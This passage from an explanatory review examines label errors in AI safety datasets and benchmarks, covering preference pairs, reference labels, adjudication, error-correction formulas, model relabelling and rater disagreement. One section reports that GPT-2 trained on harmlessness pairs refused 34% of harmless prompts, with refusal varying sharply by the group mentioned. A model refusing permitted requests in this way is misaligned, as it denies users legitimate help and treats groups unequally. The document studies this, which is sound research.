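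A rater who picks the less harmful of two harmful responses has given a correct preference label. The error appears only when someone reads "chosen" as "safe", so Kumar and colleagues go too far when they describe the PKU-SafeRLHF labels as "effectively inverted".

### What the harmlessness pairs contain

The best evidence on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs comes from an audit, *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024). Anthropic built the dataset by asking crowdworkers to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers and then pick the more harmful of two replies, without giving them a definition of harm. The auditors read 400 conversations to develop categories, then sorted a random 10% of the chosen conversations, about 4,200, by hand.

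Chehbouni and colleagues judged only 11.8% of the preferred replies acceptable, meaning that the chatbot refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the chatbot produced nonsense, repeated the question or didn't understand it. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, with explicit answers to the provocation or hostile opinions about minority groups. They call this an "illusion of choice", because the annotators were picking the less harmful of two harmful replies.

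The audit shows that splitting the pairs into "safe" and "unsafe" labels would make 43.7% of the "safe" labels wrong. It doesn't measure the flip rate, because the auditors looked only at the chosen conversations and didn't compare them with the rejected ones. The dataset could contain these proportions without any flips. The share of wrong "unsafe" labels depends on how many rejected replies were harmless, and some probably were, since crowdworkers tried provocations such as asking what one would write in alphabet soup. The paper's own writers did the audit, with one reader per conversation, so the boundaries between categories are approximate, but moderate disagreement wouldn't turn 11.8% into a majority.

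Preferences that are correct in this relative sense can still train a model badly. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small language models on the helpfulness pairs alone and on the full dataset, then tested them on harmless and harmful prompts. GPT-2, trained on the full dataset, refused 61% of the harmful prompts, up from almost none, and 34% of the harmless ones. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of its outputs, compared with 0.1% for the version trained only on helpfulness. The auditors think the model learned the confused replies that annotators had preferred to harmful ones. Its refusal rate on harmless prompts varied with the group mentioned, from 20% for "older" to 92% for "African American".

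### What language adds

Most label-noise theory assumes that each item as a whole belongs to one class, as a photograph of a cat does. But a conversation can have many turns, only one of them harmful. Zhu and colleagues faced this problem in another Anthropic dataset, of attempts to provoke a chatbot, where each whole conversation has a harmfulness score. They split the conversations into single exchanges and gave each exchange its conversation's label. One of the "errors" their algorithm then found was an exchange in which a person asks for help coming up with a plan and the assistant asks what kind of help. It was labeled "harmful", presumably because of what came later, so the original rater may well have been right about the conversation as a whole.

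Longer texts are also harder to judge, which is why Xu and colleagues include length among the features that predict a flip. Splitting 42,000 preference pairs gives 84,000 examples, but two conversations that differ only in the last reply are not independent evidence of how often raters err.

Meaning also depends on context, including the policy the reader has in mind. *CourtGuard* (2026) rechecked PKU-SafeRLHF labels against a stricter policy, and the labels that changed were mostly for responses that stated harm-related facts in a neutral tone. The original labels were based on whether the response defused the risk, and the new ones on whether someone could use it to do harm. These changes were systematic, so a model of random label noise would describe them badly.

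Harm also comes in degrees, which gives preference labels an advantage. Suppose one response contains a mild insult, the other contains a threat, and the annotator prefers the insult. Splitting this pair into category labels marks the insult safe and the threat unsafe. The insult's label is wrong if the policy forbids mild insults and correct if it tolerates them. The preference is correct under both policies, so switching between them changes the error rate of the category labels but not the flip rate of the preferences.

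## Where do reference labels come from, and what if they are wrong?

Every error rate so far depends on reference labels. A reference set is a sample of examples with these labels, which a team uses to measure error and never for training. Reference labels also contain mistakes, which can make a good labeller look bad or hide a poor labeller's errors.

### Four ways to make a reference set

The most direct way to get a reference label is to ask an expert, such as a psychologist for posts about self-harm or the policy's author for cases that depend on its wording. Experts are expensive, so teams often show them only the items that a model has flagged. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) did this outside safety, for the answer key of a medical calculation benchmark. It flagged an answer if at least four of five automated reviews found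 a problem with it. Physicians confirmed an error in all seven reviews they did at that stage. Seven is a small number, and a flagging method that was right only two times in three would still get all seven right about 6% of the time. The audit also found questions that could not be answered from the information given, and proposed changing their answers to "N/A". A safety reference set needs a similar option for garbled prompts and for replies that make no sense without the rest of the conversation.

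Another way is to have two people label every item separately and a third settle the differences. If each of the two is wrong on 5% of items and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 9.5% of items and both be wrong on 0.25%. A perfect adjudicator who reads only the disagreements therefore leaves an error rate of 0.25%. More errors survive if the two misread the policy in the same way. Some items also stay ambiguous after adjudication. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of safety failures in chatbots, two of the researchers separately labelled 240 responses as refusals, partial compliance or harmful compliance. After they reconciled every disagreement, 108 responses ended up in the ambiguous middle category. On the other 132, GPT-4o matched their label 103 times and the safety classifier Llama Guard 102 times. That is an error rate of about 22%, but the sample deliberately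 included many responses on which automatic judges disagreed, so the rate on ordinary responses is probably lower. The next section discusses whether the ambiguous items have a right answer.

A team can also hide gold items, whose answers it already knows, in the raters' ordinary queue. If a rater labels 34 of 40 unsafe gold items and 57 of 60 safe ones correctly, the estimated sensitivity is 85% and the estimated specificity is 95%. These estimates apply to the whole dataset only if the gold items are as hard as the rest. Gold items are usually easier, because teams pick items whose answers they can defend if a rater disputes them. Raters may also start to recognise items that the team reuses.

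Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, used methods related to this one to build GuardZoo, a benchmark for safety classifiers. Their 20 to 30 annotators had to pass an exam, the researchers reviewed the first 200 conversations, and random checks of new work continued every day. Daily checks catch careless annotators, but the checker can see the annotator's answer, whereas the answer to a gold item is fixed beforehand.

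The cheapest source of reference labels is a stronger model, which can relabel a whole dataset in a few hours. But its mistakes are likely to overlap with those of other models, including the classifier being tested.

### Blinding, separation and age

Reviewers should label an item before they see its observed label. A reviewer who sees the label first tends to ask whether it is defensible, and so often accepts a label they would not have chosen themselves. If seeing the label makes reviewers accept half of the errors they would otherwise have caught, they will estimate a 10% error rate as 5%.

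*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 synthetic records of AI agents using tools, each with a safe or unsafe verdict. The unsafe records also have labels for where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm resulted. Five team members audited all 1,000 records, with two reviewers per record and a third to resolve disagreements. They started from the existing labels and checked whether the record supported them. They changed only five verdicts, four of them from unsafe to safe, but they changed 165 of the finer labels, including the failure type on 67 records, about 13% of the unsafe ones.

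In a separate study, three graduate students labelled 50 of the unsafe records from scratch. Their failure types matched the audit-corrected ones only 67% of the time, and their labels for source and harm matched 85% of the time. Some of the disagreement comes from blurred category boundaries, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, and the students may have been wrong in some cases. The students didn't relabel the safe/unsafe verdicts, so there is no similar check on the 0.5% change rate for those. Automated filters had already removed many bad records, which would keep that rate low, but it is probably closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the error rate.

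Reviewers should also not see each other's labels, a model's verdict, or the reason an item is in the queue. *CourtGuard* changed a benchmark label only when three human auditors unanimously agreed with the model's reasoning. That standard is demanding, but the auditors' judgments were not independent, because all three had read the same persuasive explanation. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, hid the judge's decision from their annotators when checking the judge on spoken requests. Disputed items should also be mixed with undisputed ones, because reviewers who know that every item is disputed will expect to find errors.

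The reference set also has to stay out of training. A classifier partly memorises the labels of its training examples, so testing on them understates its error rate. Deleting exact duplicates isn't enough, because the classifier could still score well on a test prompt by recognising the topic from a related training prompt. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the technical report on a family of small prompt filters from the company Astroware AI, describes a synthetic corpus that pairs harmful prompts with harmless counterparts on the same topic and in similar words. Many prompts also have disguised and translated versions. The developers assign each group of related prompts entirely to training, evaluation or testing.

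If a team keeps rewriting a judge's instructions until the judge agrees with the reference labels, that agreement no longer measures how the judge will do on new items. The team then needs a fresh reference set, just as it would if it had trained the judge on those labels.

Reference labels also go out of date when the policy changes. If a revision changes the right answer for 6% of a reference set of 2,000 items, a classifier that follows the new policy perfectly will appear to make 120 errors against the old labels, while one that still follows the old policy may appear to make none. If the team has recorded which clause decided each label, it can relabel only the items that depend on the revised clauses. It should then score the classifier once against both the old and the new labels, so that nobody mistakes the change in policy for a change in the classifier.

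### The effect of an imperfect reference

Suppose the observed label is wrong with probability $e_1$ and the reference label with probability $e_2$, and there are only two possible labels. The two disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If the errors are independent, the disagreement rate is

$$d = e_1(1-e_2) + e_2(1-e_1) = e_1 + e_2 - 2e_1e_2.$$

If a rater is wrong on 10% of items and the reference is independently wrong on 5%, the rater appears to have an error rate of 14%. The rater alone is wrong on 9.5% of items and the reference alone on 4.5%, and all of these disagreements count as rater errors. On another 0.5%, both are wrong, which looks like agreement.

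The distortion is proportionally worse for good labellers. Against the same reference, a rater who is wrong 2% of the time appears to be wrong 6.8% of the time. If the reference's error rate is known, the formula can be turned round:

$$e_1 = \frac{d - e_2}{1 - 2e_2},$$

which gives (0.14 − 0.05)/0.90, or 10%, for the first rater.

Errors are often not independent, though. A harmful request disguised as a chemistry exercise may fool both the rater and the expert, and two language models may have learned the same bad habit from the same text. If $j$ is the share of items on which both labels are wrong, then

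$$d = e_1 + e_2 - 2j.$$

In the table, the rater's error rate stays at 10% and the reference's at 5%, and the only thing that varies is how many of the reference's errors the rater also makes.

| Reference errors that the rater shares | Both wrong | Rater's apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 0.5% | 14% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 80% | 4% | 7% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% |

The apparent error rate is correct only when the rater shares exactly half of the reference's errors. A rater who shares more than half looks better than they are. The disagreement rate alone can't distinguish these cases. An apparent rate of 7% could come from a rater who is wrong 10% of the time and shares four fifths of the reference's errors, or from one who is wrong 2% of the time and makes errors independently of the reference.

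When unsafe items are rare, a small error rate in the reference labels can badly distort an estimate of sensitivity. Suppose 500 of 10,000 items are unsafe, and the reference has a sensitivity and specificity of 95%. It correctly labels 475 unsafe items as unsafe, but also labels 475 safe items as unsafe. Of these 950 items, a perfect classifier flags only the 475 that are truly unsafe, so its measured sensitivity is 475/950, or 50%. Its measured specificity is 99.7%, close to the true value of 100%.

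*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the general point that scoring a judge against fallible human labels measures its agreement with the humans, not its accuracy, and gives a correction. Let $\pi$ be the base rate, $s$ and $q$ the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate, and $s_R$ and $q_R$ the same rates for the reference. If the two make their errors independently within each true class, then

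$$P(\text{both label it unsafe}) = s_R\,\pi s + q_R\,(1-\pi)q,$$

$$P(\text{only the judge does}) = (1-s_R)\,\pi s + (1-q_R)(1-\pi)q.$$

We can count the left-hand sides, so if $s_R$ and $q_R$ are known, there are two equations for the two unknowns $\pi s$ and $(1-\pi)q$. They have a unique solution unless $s_R = q_R$, in which case the reference is no better than chance. In the example, the left-hand sides are 4.75% and 0.25%, which gives $\pi s$ = 5% and $(1-\pi)q$ = 0, so the judge raises no false alarms. The reference marks 9.5% of items as unsafe, which implies a base rate of (0.095 − 0.05)/0.90, or 5%. Dividing $\pi s$ by that gives the judge's correct sensitivity of 100%.

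When the base rate is low, a small mistake about the reference's error rates can cause large errors in the corrected estimates. If the team believes that the reference's false-positive rate is 4% when it is really 5%, the same calculation gives a base rate of 6% and a sensitivity of 83% for a classifier that makes no mistakes. The team can learn the reference's error rates only by comparing it with a more accurate source of labels. If the judge and the reference tend to get the same hard items wrong, the independence assumption fails and the correction can make the estimate worse.

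### Checking only the disagreements

Teams often save money by comparing the observed labels with a second set, usually from a model, and sending only the disagreements to people, as CRADLE Bench did with its psychologist. This misses errors that both sets share. Suppose a team checks 1,000 items this way and finds 100 disagreements. Experts review those 100 and decide that the observed label was wrong in 60 of them, so the team reports an error rate of 6%. If both labels are wrong on 3% of the other 900 items, there are another 27 errors, and the true rate is 8.7%.

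In safety data, these hidden errors are likely to include some of the worst ones. If a tired rater marks a blunt request for a bomb recipe as safe, the model will flag it and the two labels will disagree, but a well-disguised request may get past both the rater and the model.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Guard*, built training data for a safety filter by having a language model, GLM-5.1, relabel about 1.9 million examples from existing datasets. If the new label matched the original, they kept the example without further checks. If it didn't, the model labelled it three more times. When all three attempts supported a new label, experts either confirmed the change or removed the example. When the attempts were split, the example was labelled "borderline". About 1.12 million examples remained.

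Three attempts by one model will usually repeat its consistent mistakes, so the vote mostly catches random ones. If the original label was right and the model was consistently wrong, the expert's rejection of the change also removes the example from the dataset, so the filter isn't trained on a case that is hard for models. The procedure may still be a reasonable way to clean training data, but it can't show how many of the original labels were wrong.

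The remedy is to check a random sample of the agreements too. If the team in the example reviews 100 of the 900 agreed items, it should expect to find about three errors. Each represents nine errors among the 900, which gives an estimate of 27, the number that was missing. An estimate based on only three errors is very rough, though. The section on sampling covers how many items to check.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests a more elaborate version, in which several AI judges label every item and people audit a random subset of about 5% to 15%. One experiment reversed all the judges' signals on the same 8% of items, so that they failed together. Another raised the correlation between their errors from about 0.16 to 0.82. The estimates remained valid in both experiments because validity comes from the randomness of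 the audits, so bad judges only increase the number of human labels needed.

### HaloGuard's audit of its own failures

Astroware's July 2026 report on HaloGuard gives recent figures on benchmark errors. HaloGuard is a filter that decides whether a user's prompt is harmful under a written policy of 46 parts, which the developers call a constitution. The developers reviewed 1,420 failures from two consecutive rounds of testing in English to find out whether the filter or the public benchmarks were wrong when they disagreed. They checked each failure against the constitution and classified it as a filter error, a benchmark mislabel, or a controversial case.

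The benchmark's label was wrong in 731 of the failures (51.5%), the filter was wrong in 648 (45.6%), and 41 (2.9%) were controversial. Mislabels made up 77% of apparent misses, where the benchmark labelled a prompt harmful and the filter passed it, but only 3% of apparent false alarms. With the total, these percentages imply roughly 930 apparent misses and 490 apparent false alarms. The mislabelled prompts included "Tell me a joke about men" and a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you".

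The developers then corrected the mislabels and recalculated the error rates. For the smaller version of the filter, the false-negative rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1%, and the false-positive rate from 4.3% to 3.2%.

The audit is good evidence that the filter rarely misses prompts that are harmful under both the benchmark's labels and the constitution. It doesn't measure the benchmarks' error rate, because the 77% is a share of the filter's misses. Those misses were 9.5% of the prompts labelled harmful, so the audit suggests that roughly 7% of the benchmarks' "harmful" labels are wrong by HaloGuard's standard. Nobody reviewed the "harmful" labels on prompts that the filter also flagged.

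The bigger gap is among prompts that the filter and the benchmark both called safe. Any harmful prompt in that group is a miss that the audit could not find. The filter's published precision and recall imply about two safe prompts for every harmful one. At that ratio, if only 2% of the prompts that both called safe were harmful, the corrected false-negative rate would be nearly 7% instead of 3.1%. The developers describe their corrected figures as conservative because they still count controversial and unreviewed failures as errors. In one of the two rounds, they had reviewed 74% of the misses and 63% of the false alarms. The figures are therefore conservative about the failures, but they don't account for prompts that the filter and the benchmark both got wrong.

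The reviewers judged each prompt by HaloGuard's own constitution, which the developers had also used to generate the filter's training data, so any blind spot in the constitution would affect both the training data and the reviewers' judgments. The report doesn't identify the reviewers or say whether they knew which answer was the filter's.

The developers say the gap between 77% and 3% arises because benchmark annotators tend to label borderline prompts harmful. A constitution more permissive than the benchmarks' policies would produce the same pattern, because most of the filter's misses would count as correct under it, but hardly any of its false alarms would. There is some reason to suspect that the constitution is more permissive. By design, HaloGuard gives a score near zero to an insult that asks for nothing, because it isn't a harmful request. On ToxicChat, a toxic-language benchmark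 and one of the seven used, passing such an insult would count as a miss, but a reviewer following the constitution would call the benchmark's label wrong.

*CourtGuard* found errors in the opposite direction in ToxicChat. Its auditors, applying policies from OpenAI and the industry group MLCommons, changed 14.4% of ToxicChat's labels and 14.7% of BeaverTails's. They reviewed content that the CourtGuard system had flagged as a violation despite the benchmark's label, so the changes went from safe to unsafe. Both audits can be right under their own policies, but neither audit's error rate for ToxicChat holds under the other's policies.

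The corrected false-positive rate is hard to reconcile with the rest of the report. The developers say that the number of false alarms barely changed and that the rate fell because relabeling some misses as safe increased the number of safe prompts. But the number of safe prompts would have to grow by about a third to cut the rate from 4.3% to 3.2%. The relabeled misses are less than a tenth of the harmful prompts, which are outnumbered by safe ones. Averaging over benchmarks with very different mixes of safe and harmful prompts might explain the discrepancy. The report also gives two different false-negative rates for the larger version of the filter, 7.7% and 9.6%.

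### Relabelling whole datasets

Relabelling everything avoids the problem of looking only at failures, but most projects can manage it only if models do much of the labelling. GuardZoo contains 32,460 conversations from nine public safety datasets. Mo and colleagues had three models from different companies label each conversation as safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, choose from 15 categories of harm. They accepted a label only if all three models agreed on both parts. All three agreed on 20,133 conversations (62%), and human annotators decided the other 12,327.

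Mo and colleagues call GuardZoo "human-annotated", but people labelled only 38% of it. Errors that all three models share remain in the rest. These errors are probably more common among the "safe" labels, because the models must also agree on the categories before an "unsafe" label is accepted. The paper doesn't report how many of the original labels changed, so it provides no estimate of the error rates of the nine source datasets.

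ATBench's audit had the opposite weakness. People read every record, so no agreement went unchecked, but they could see the labels.

The Protect project, at the company FutureAGI, published its changes to the labels. In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) collected public and private data on toxicity, sexism, privacy and attempts to hijack a model's instructions. They found that many of the original labels seemed to be based on keywords instead of a reading of the content. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to reason about each item and propose a label.

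| | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 48,218 | 17,004 |
| Labels the teacher disagreed with | 20.9% | 20.3% |
| Safe changed to unsafe | 341 | 1,353 |
| Unsafe changed to safe | 9,738 | 2,104 |

For text, 97% of the proposed changes went from unsafe to safe, which is the direction you would expect from keyword labelling. Avinash and colleagues call these corrections of false positives. Their evidence is a series of "qualitative audits" in which they looked at samples of the teacher's proposals and refined the process, but they don't report how often the proposals were right. For images, they decided to keep every original "unsafe" label, so the 2,104 proposals to mark such images safe should not have taken effect. The project therefore adopted at most 1,353 image changes, or 8% of the images, although the published disagreement rate is 20.3%.

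The totals in the table equal the project's training and test items combined, so Gemini, the teacher model, relabelled the test data too. Protect's filters were therefore trained on Gemini's labels and scored against them. Where Gemini was consistently wrong, a filter that copied the mistake was marked correct, and competitors such as GPT-4.1 were marked wrong for giving the right answer. The team left Gemini out of the comparison because it had been the teacher, but Protect's filters have a milder form of the same advantage.

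When a model disagrees with a label, the model may be the one that is wrong. How much this matters depends on the model. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of the test portion of HH-RLHF. An algorithm picked out 450 suspicious pairs from 8,552, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 191 of them to be label errors. The researchers then gave the same pairs to Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. At least two of the three models confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed only 38. The counts differed mainly because some models were stricter than others about calling a label wrong. The audit's error rate for the test pairs was therefore 2.2% by Gemini's judgment alone, 1.4% if at least two models had to agree, and 0.4% if all three did.

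People can estimate the error rate of the original labels by checking a random sample of the labels a model changed and another of those it left unchanged, without knowing which are which. Suppose experts did this for Protect's text data, where the model changed 20.9% of the labels, and they upheld 80% of the changes and found errors in 3% of the unchanged labels. The error rate of the original labels would be 0.209 × 0.80 + 0.791 × 0.03, or about 19%. If they upheld only half of the changes, it would be about 13%.

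## When raters disagree, is one of them in error?

Two careful raters can read the same chatbot reply under the same instructions and give it opposite labels. An adjudicator can pick one label for the reference set, but that doesn't prove the other rater made a mistake. Whether they did depends on why the two raters disagreed.

Oesterling and colleagues separate three causes of disagreement. Raters can make errors by misreading the item or the task. The policy can be ambiguous, as when a ban on "offensive language" doesn't specify whether it covers quoting a slur to explain it. And raters who read the policy the same way can still hold different values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, add a fourth cause, which is that some raters have no settled view and answer only because the form requires it.

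| Cause | On a second look, the rater would | Is the label an error? | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | usually correct it, unless they misread the task itself | Yes | Clearer instructions, quality checks |
| Ambiguous policy | usually repeat it | Not until the policy settles the question | Rewriting the policy |
| Different values | usually repeat it | Only if a policy settles the question | Deciding whose judgement counts |
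| No settled view | often change it | It carries little information either way | Dropping the item or allowing "no opinion" |

The causes of disagreement overlap, since clarifying an ambiguous rule often means choosing between values. Sometimes raters disagree because the item itself doesn't contain enough information to settle the label. In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, raters with AI-safety backgrounds followed written guidelines and reached an average kappa of 0.85 on one half of the benchmark and 0.74 on the other. On maliciously edited images, kappa was only 0.63, because raters often couldn't tell from the picture what the person who requested the edit had intended, and better raters would have the same problem.

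*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a count of disagreements in two general preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. If the shares were exactly 30% and a quarter, disagreement would reveal errors in 7.5% of examples. That figure would not include examples where all the raters made the same error.

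### Inferring a rater's rules

Oesterling and colleagues infer why raters disagree from labels the raters have already given, and call the result an annotator policy model. Asking raters for written explanations costs money, and people often misreport their own reasons.

They start with a vocabulary. GPT-4o listed the safety-relevant words and phrases in BeaverTails, and the researchers merged near-duplicates until 483 concepts remained, such as "ammunition". A program then marks which concepts each text contains, about ten on average. These marks only record what is in the text, so any difference between two raters has to come from how they respond to it. Finally, the researchers fit a small model to each rater's labels. One version is a logistic regression,

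$$P(\text{rater } k \text{ labels } x \text{ unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_k + \sum_j w_{kj}\, c_j(x))}}, \qquad w_{kj} \ge 0,$$

where $c_j(x)$ is 1 if text $x$ contains concept $j$ and 0 otherwise, $w_{kj}$ is the weight that rater $k$ gives the concept, and $b_k$ is the rater's starting point. Because no weight is negative, a concept can only make a text look more harmful. The other version learns rules of the form "if these concepts appear together, label it unsafe". Subtracting one rater's rules from another's shows where they differ.

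To test the method, the researchers had GPT-4o act as two raters, one told to treat weapons as safe and the other told to treat drugs as safe. The fitted models recovered the difference. The researchers also edited texts to remove the concepts that, according to a fitted model, had led to an "unsafe" label. In most cases the rater, again a language model, changed its label as predicted.

The regression matched the five models' labels 73% to 82% of the time on BeaverTails and 74% to 79% on WildGuardMix, although the paper's abstract reports an accuracy above 80% on labels from language models. The rule-based version caught only 47% of the texts that one of the models had labelled unsafe. A fitted policy summarises a rater's main habits and can't show whether a particular label was a slip.

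The human ratings came from DICES, a dataset of 350 conversations between a chatbot and a user trying to provoke it, each rated by 123 people. The raters were supposed to judge the chatbot's replies, and safety experts supplied a reference label for each conversation. Comparing each rater's rules with rules fitted to the experts' labels revealed several habits. Some raters marked a conversation unsafe when the user was abusive, even if the chatbot replied well. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic.

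Oesterling and colleagues class the first habit as a misreading of the task and the other two as gaps in the policy. This is their interpretation, since, as they acknowledge, the models show what raters disagree about but not why. A rater who marks a change of subject as unsafe may have found the policy unclear, or may have understood it and believe that a chatbot should push back. A team could find out by adding an explicit rule on changes of subject and having the same raters relabel the items. If the disagreement disappears, the wording was probably the cause. If raters apply the new rule but say it is a bad one, they disagree about values.

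### Answers without a settled view

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the same thing happens when raters score chatbots, and that training then treats their scores as human values.

The basic test is to give a rater the same item again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this with ten people, who compared pairs of chatbot replies twice, three days apart. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 74% when they had first called one reply much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters saw pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order, and every new score was within one point of the old one on a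 five-point scale. Neither study used safety labels, and their results probably differ partly because they measured consistency differently, since a one-point change can turn a mild preference into a tie.

Few public datasets contain planned repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental ones. People in PRISM scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale, and people in PluriHarms scored how harmful prompts were. A program found pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and the researchers called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

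| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. A table in the paper's appendix gives a rate of 54.9% at the same thresholds, from a pool of 43,933 pairs, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Many of the pairs counted as inconsistent aren't repeats. Of the 136 in PRISM, only 65 had the same reply to the same prompt. In the other 71, the rater scored two different replies and may have had good reason to prefer one. The 673 PluriHarms comparisons come from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers considered only three of those pairs equivalent. In the other four, one prompt was more harmful, so a coherent rater should have scored it higher. By the appendix's definition, raters did so by more than 15 points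 in 106 cases, which are counted among the 240 "inconsistencies".

On the three equivalent pairs, the two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 82 of 281 comparisons (29%) and by more than 30 in 47 (17%). The share above 30 points ranged from 5% on one pair to 24% on the pair requesting help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, where one rater gave 100 to one wording and 0 to the other. These rates are better evidence of unstable judgement, although three pairs are a weak basis for a general estimate.

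In PRISM, 44 cases involved exactly the same prompt, reply and model. The researchers judged that in 25 of them the rater had no real preference. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. PRISM raters scored replies within conversations, so some of the variation may reflect earlier turns. The variation is also weak evidence about safety labels, because someone whose liking for a greeting varies this much would presumably still call it safe every time.

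Ghafouri and colleagues recommend making 5% to 8% of each rater's items repeats, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat and at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. This adds little work and will expose people who answer at random. It won't precisely measure anyone else's consistency, since a rater who changes their mind on 10% of items has a 12% chance of showing no changes in 20 repeats.

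### Does removing inconsistent raters correct the verdict?

The paper reports that filtering out highly inconsistent raters flips the majority harm verdict on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points. The experiment doesn't show that the original verdicts on those prompts were wrong.

The filter used a different measure from the 15-point gap. Language models sorted the prompts into harm themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For rater $a$ and theme $t$, the inconsistency ratio was

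$$R_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s scores within theme } t}{\text{average variance of equally many of } a\text{'s scores, drawn at random}}.$$

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across all prompts. The researchers split the raters at the median ratio and found that the more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

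The flips come from a simulation in which the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of the more consistent raters reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels of the less consistent raters reversed it on 11. The headline figure of 18.6% seems to combine both comparisons, since 28 flips would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts. In that case, removing the inconsistent raters flipped the verdict on only about 11% of prompts.

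Some flips would happen whichever raters were removed. If 55% of people consider a prompt harmful, a majority of a random panel of five will vote "harmful" only 59% of the time. Splitting the raters into random halves and counting the flips again would show how many are due to inconsistency, but the paper doesn't report that comparison alongside these numbers.

Even a real change of majority doesn't show which majority was right, and the raters counted as consistent here may be judging by topic. Suppose a theme contains a question about the warning signs of self-harm and a request for methods. A rater who scores them 5 and 95 has a high variance within the theme. A rater who gives 90 to anything that mentions self-harm has zero variance and so counts as more consistent, but is wrong about the first prompt under most safety policies. Raters who judge by topic therefore get better consistency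 ratios. Judging by topic also raises harm scores, which may explain part of the correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and mean harm score. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the same correlation as a sign that unstable judgements lean permissive.

To choose between these readings, someone would have to write reference labels for the flipped prompts under a stated policy. The researchers leave open whether filtering by consistency improves models trained on the labels. They also found that age, education, politics and the other traits they tested barely predicted a rater's inconsistency, so a team can't use those traits to screen raters in advance.

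### Three psychiatrists

If ordinary raters disagree because they lack expertise, experts should agree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested this in mental health. Four language models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) each answered 90 invented messages from people in distress. Three certified psychiatrists attended a 90-minute calibration session and then separately scored all 360 responses from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including potential harm, correctness and empathy, without knowing which model had written each one.

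The three psychiatrists agreed poorly. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between responses instead of between raters, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the factors, and anything below 0.40 conventionally counts as poor. Averaging their scores raised the pooled correlation from 0.269 to 0.525, which still rates only as fair.

The lowest figure was for boundaries, or how clearly the response stated the limits of an AI. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Rater A gave 170 responses a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews, C said a response deserved a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists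 hold coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, which further calibration couldn't reconcile.

For at least this factor, ambiguity in the written rubric may explain part of the disagreement. The rubric requires a "clear role statement" for a 4, which supports C. But it describes a 2 as both lacking a disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis, so a response that suggests seeing a doctor, doesn't diagnose anything and never mentions being an AI has no obvious score. The two psychiatrists may well also disagree about what an AI should say.

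Two other findings need correcting. The paper describes Rater C as seeing the most potential harm because C's harm scores were the highest, but a 5 in the rubric means no foreseeable harm, so C saw the least. The paper also says that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, but its table shows slightly more disagreement on responses about hallucinations. Disagreement varied little between topics anyway, with an average deviation of 0.60 points for suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for ADHD.

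The low correlations also partly reflect how safe the responses were. The three raters' average scores for severity of harm were 3.9, 4.3 and 4.7 out of 5. When almost every response is fairly safe, there is little variation in safety for the raters to agree on, and small differences in strictness dominate the statistic. The study included only three psychiatrists, who rated each response once, so it can't show how often they would have changed their own scores on a second rating. C's uniform 2s seem to reflect a settled standard, but the other ratings may not.

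### One right answer, or a spread of answers?

One view is that each item has one correct label, set by the written policy. This standard is practical, because a filter has to block a message or let it through, and the company that runs it should be able to say which rule it applied. Röttger and colleagues found that agreement rose sharply when raters had detailed guidelines, which suggests that much apparent diversity of opinion disappears when people have a rule to follow. On this view, any disagreement that remains shows that the rule needs work.

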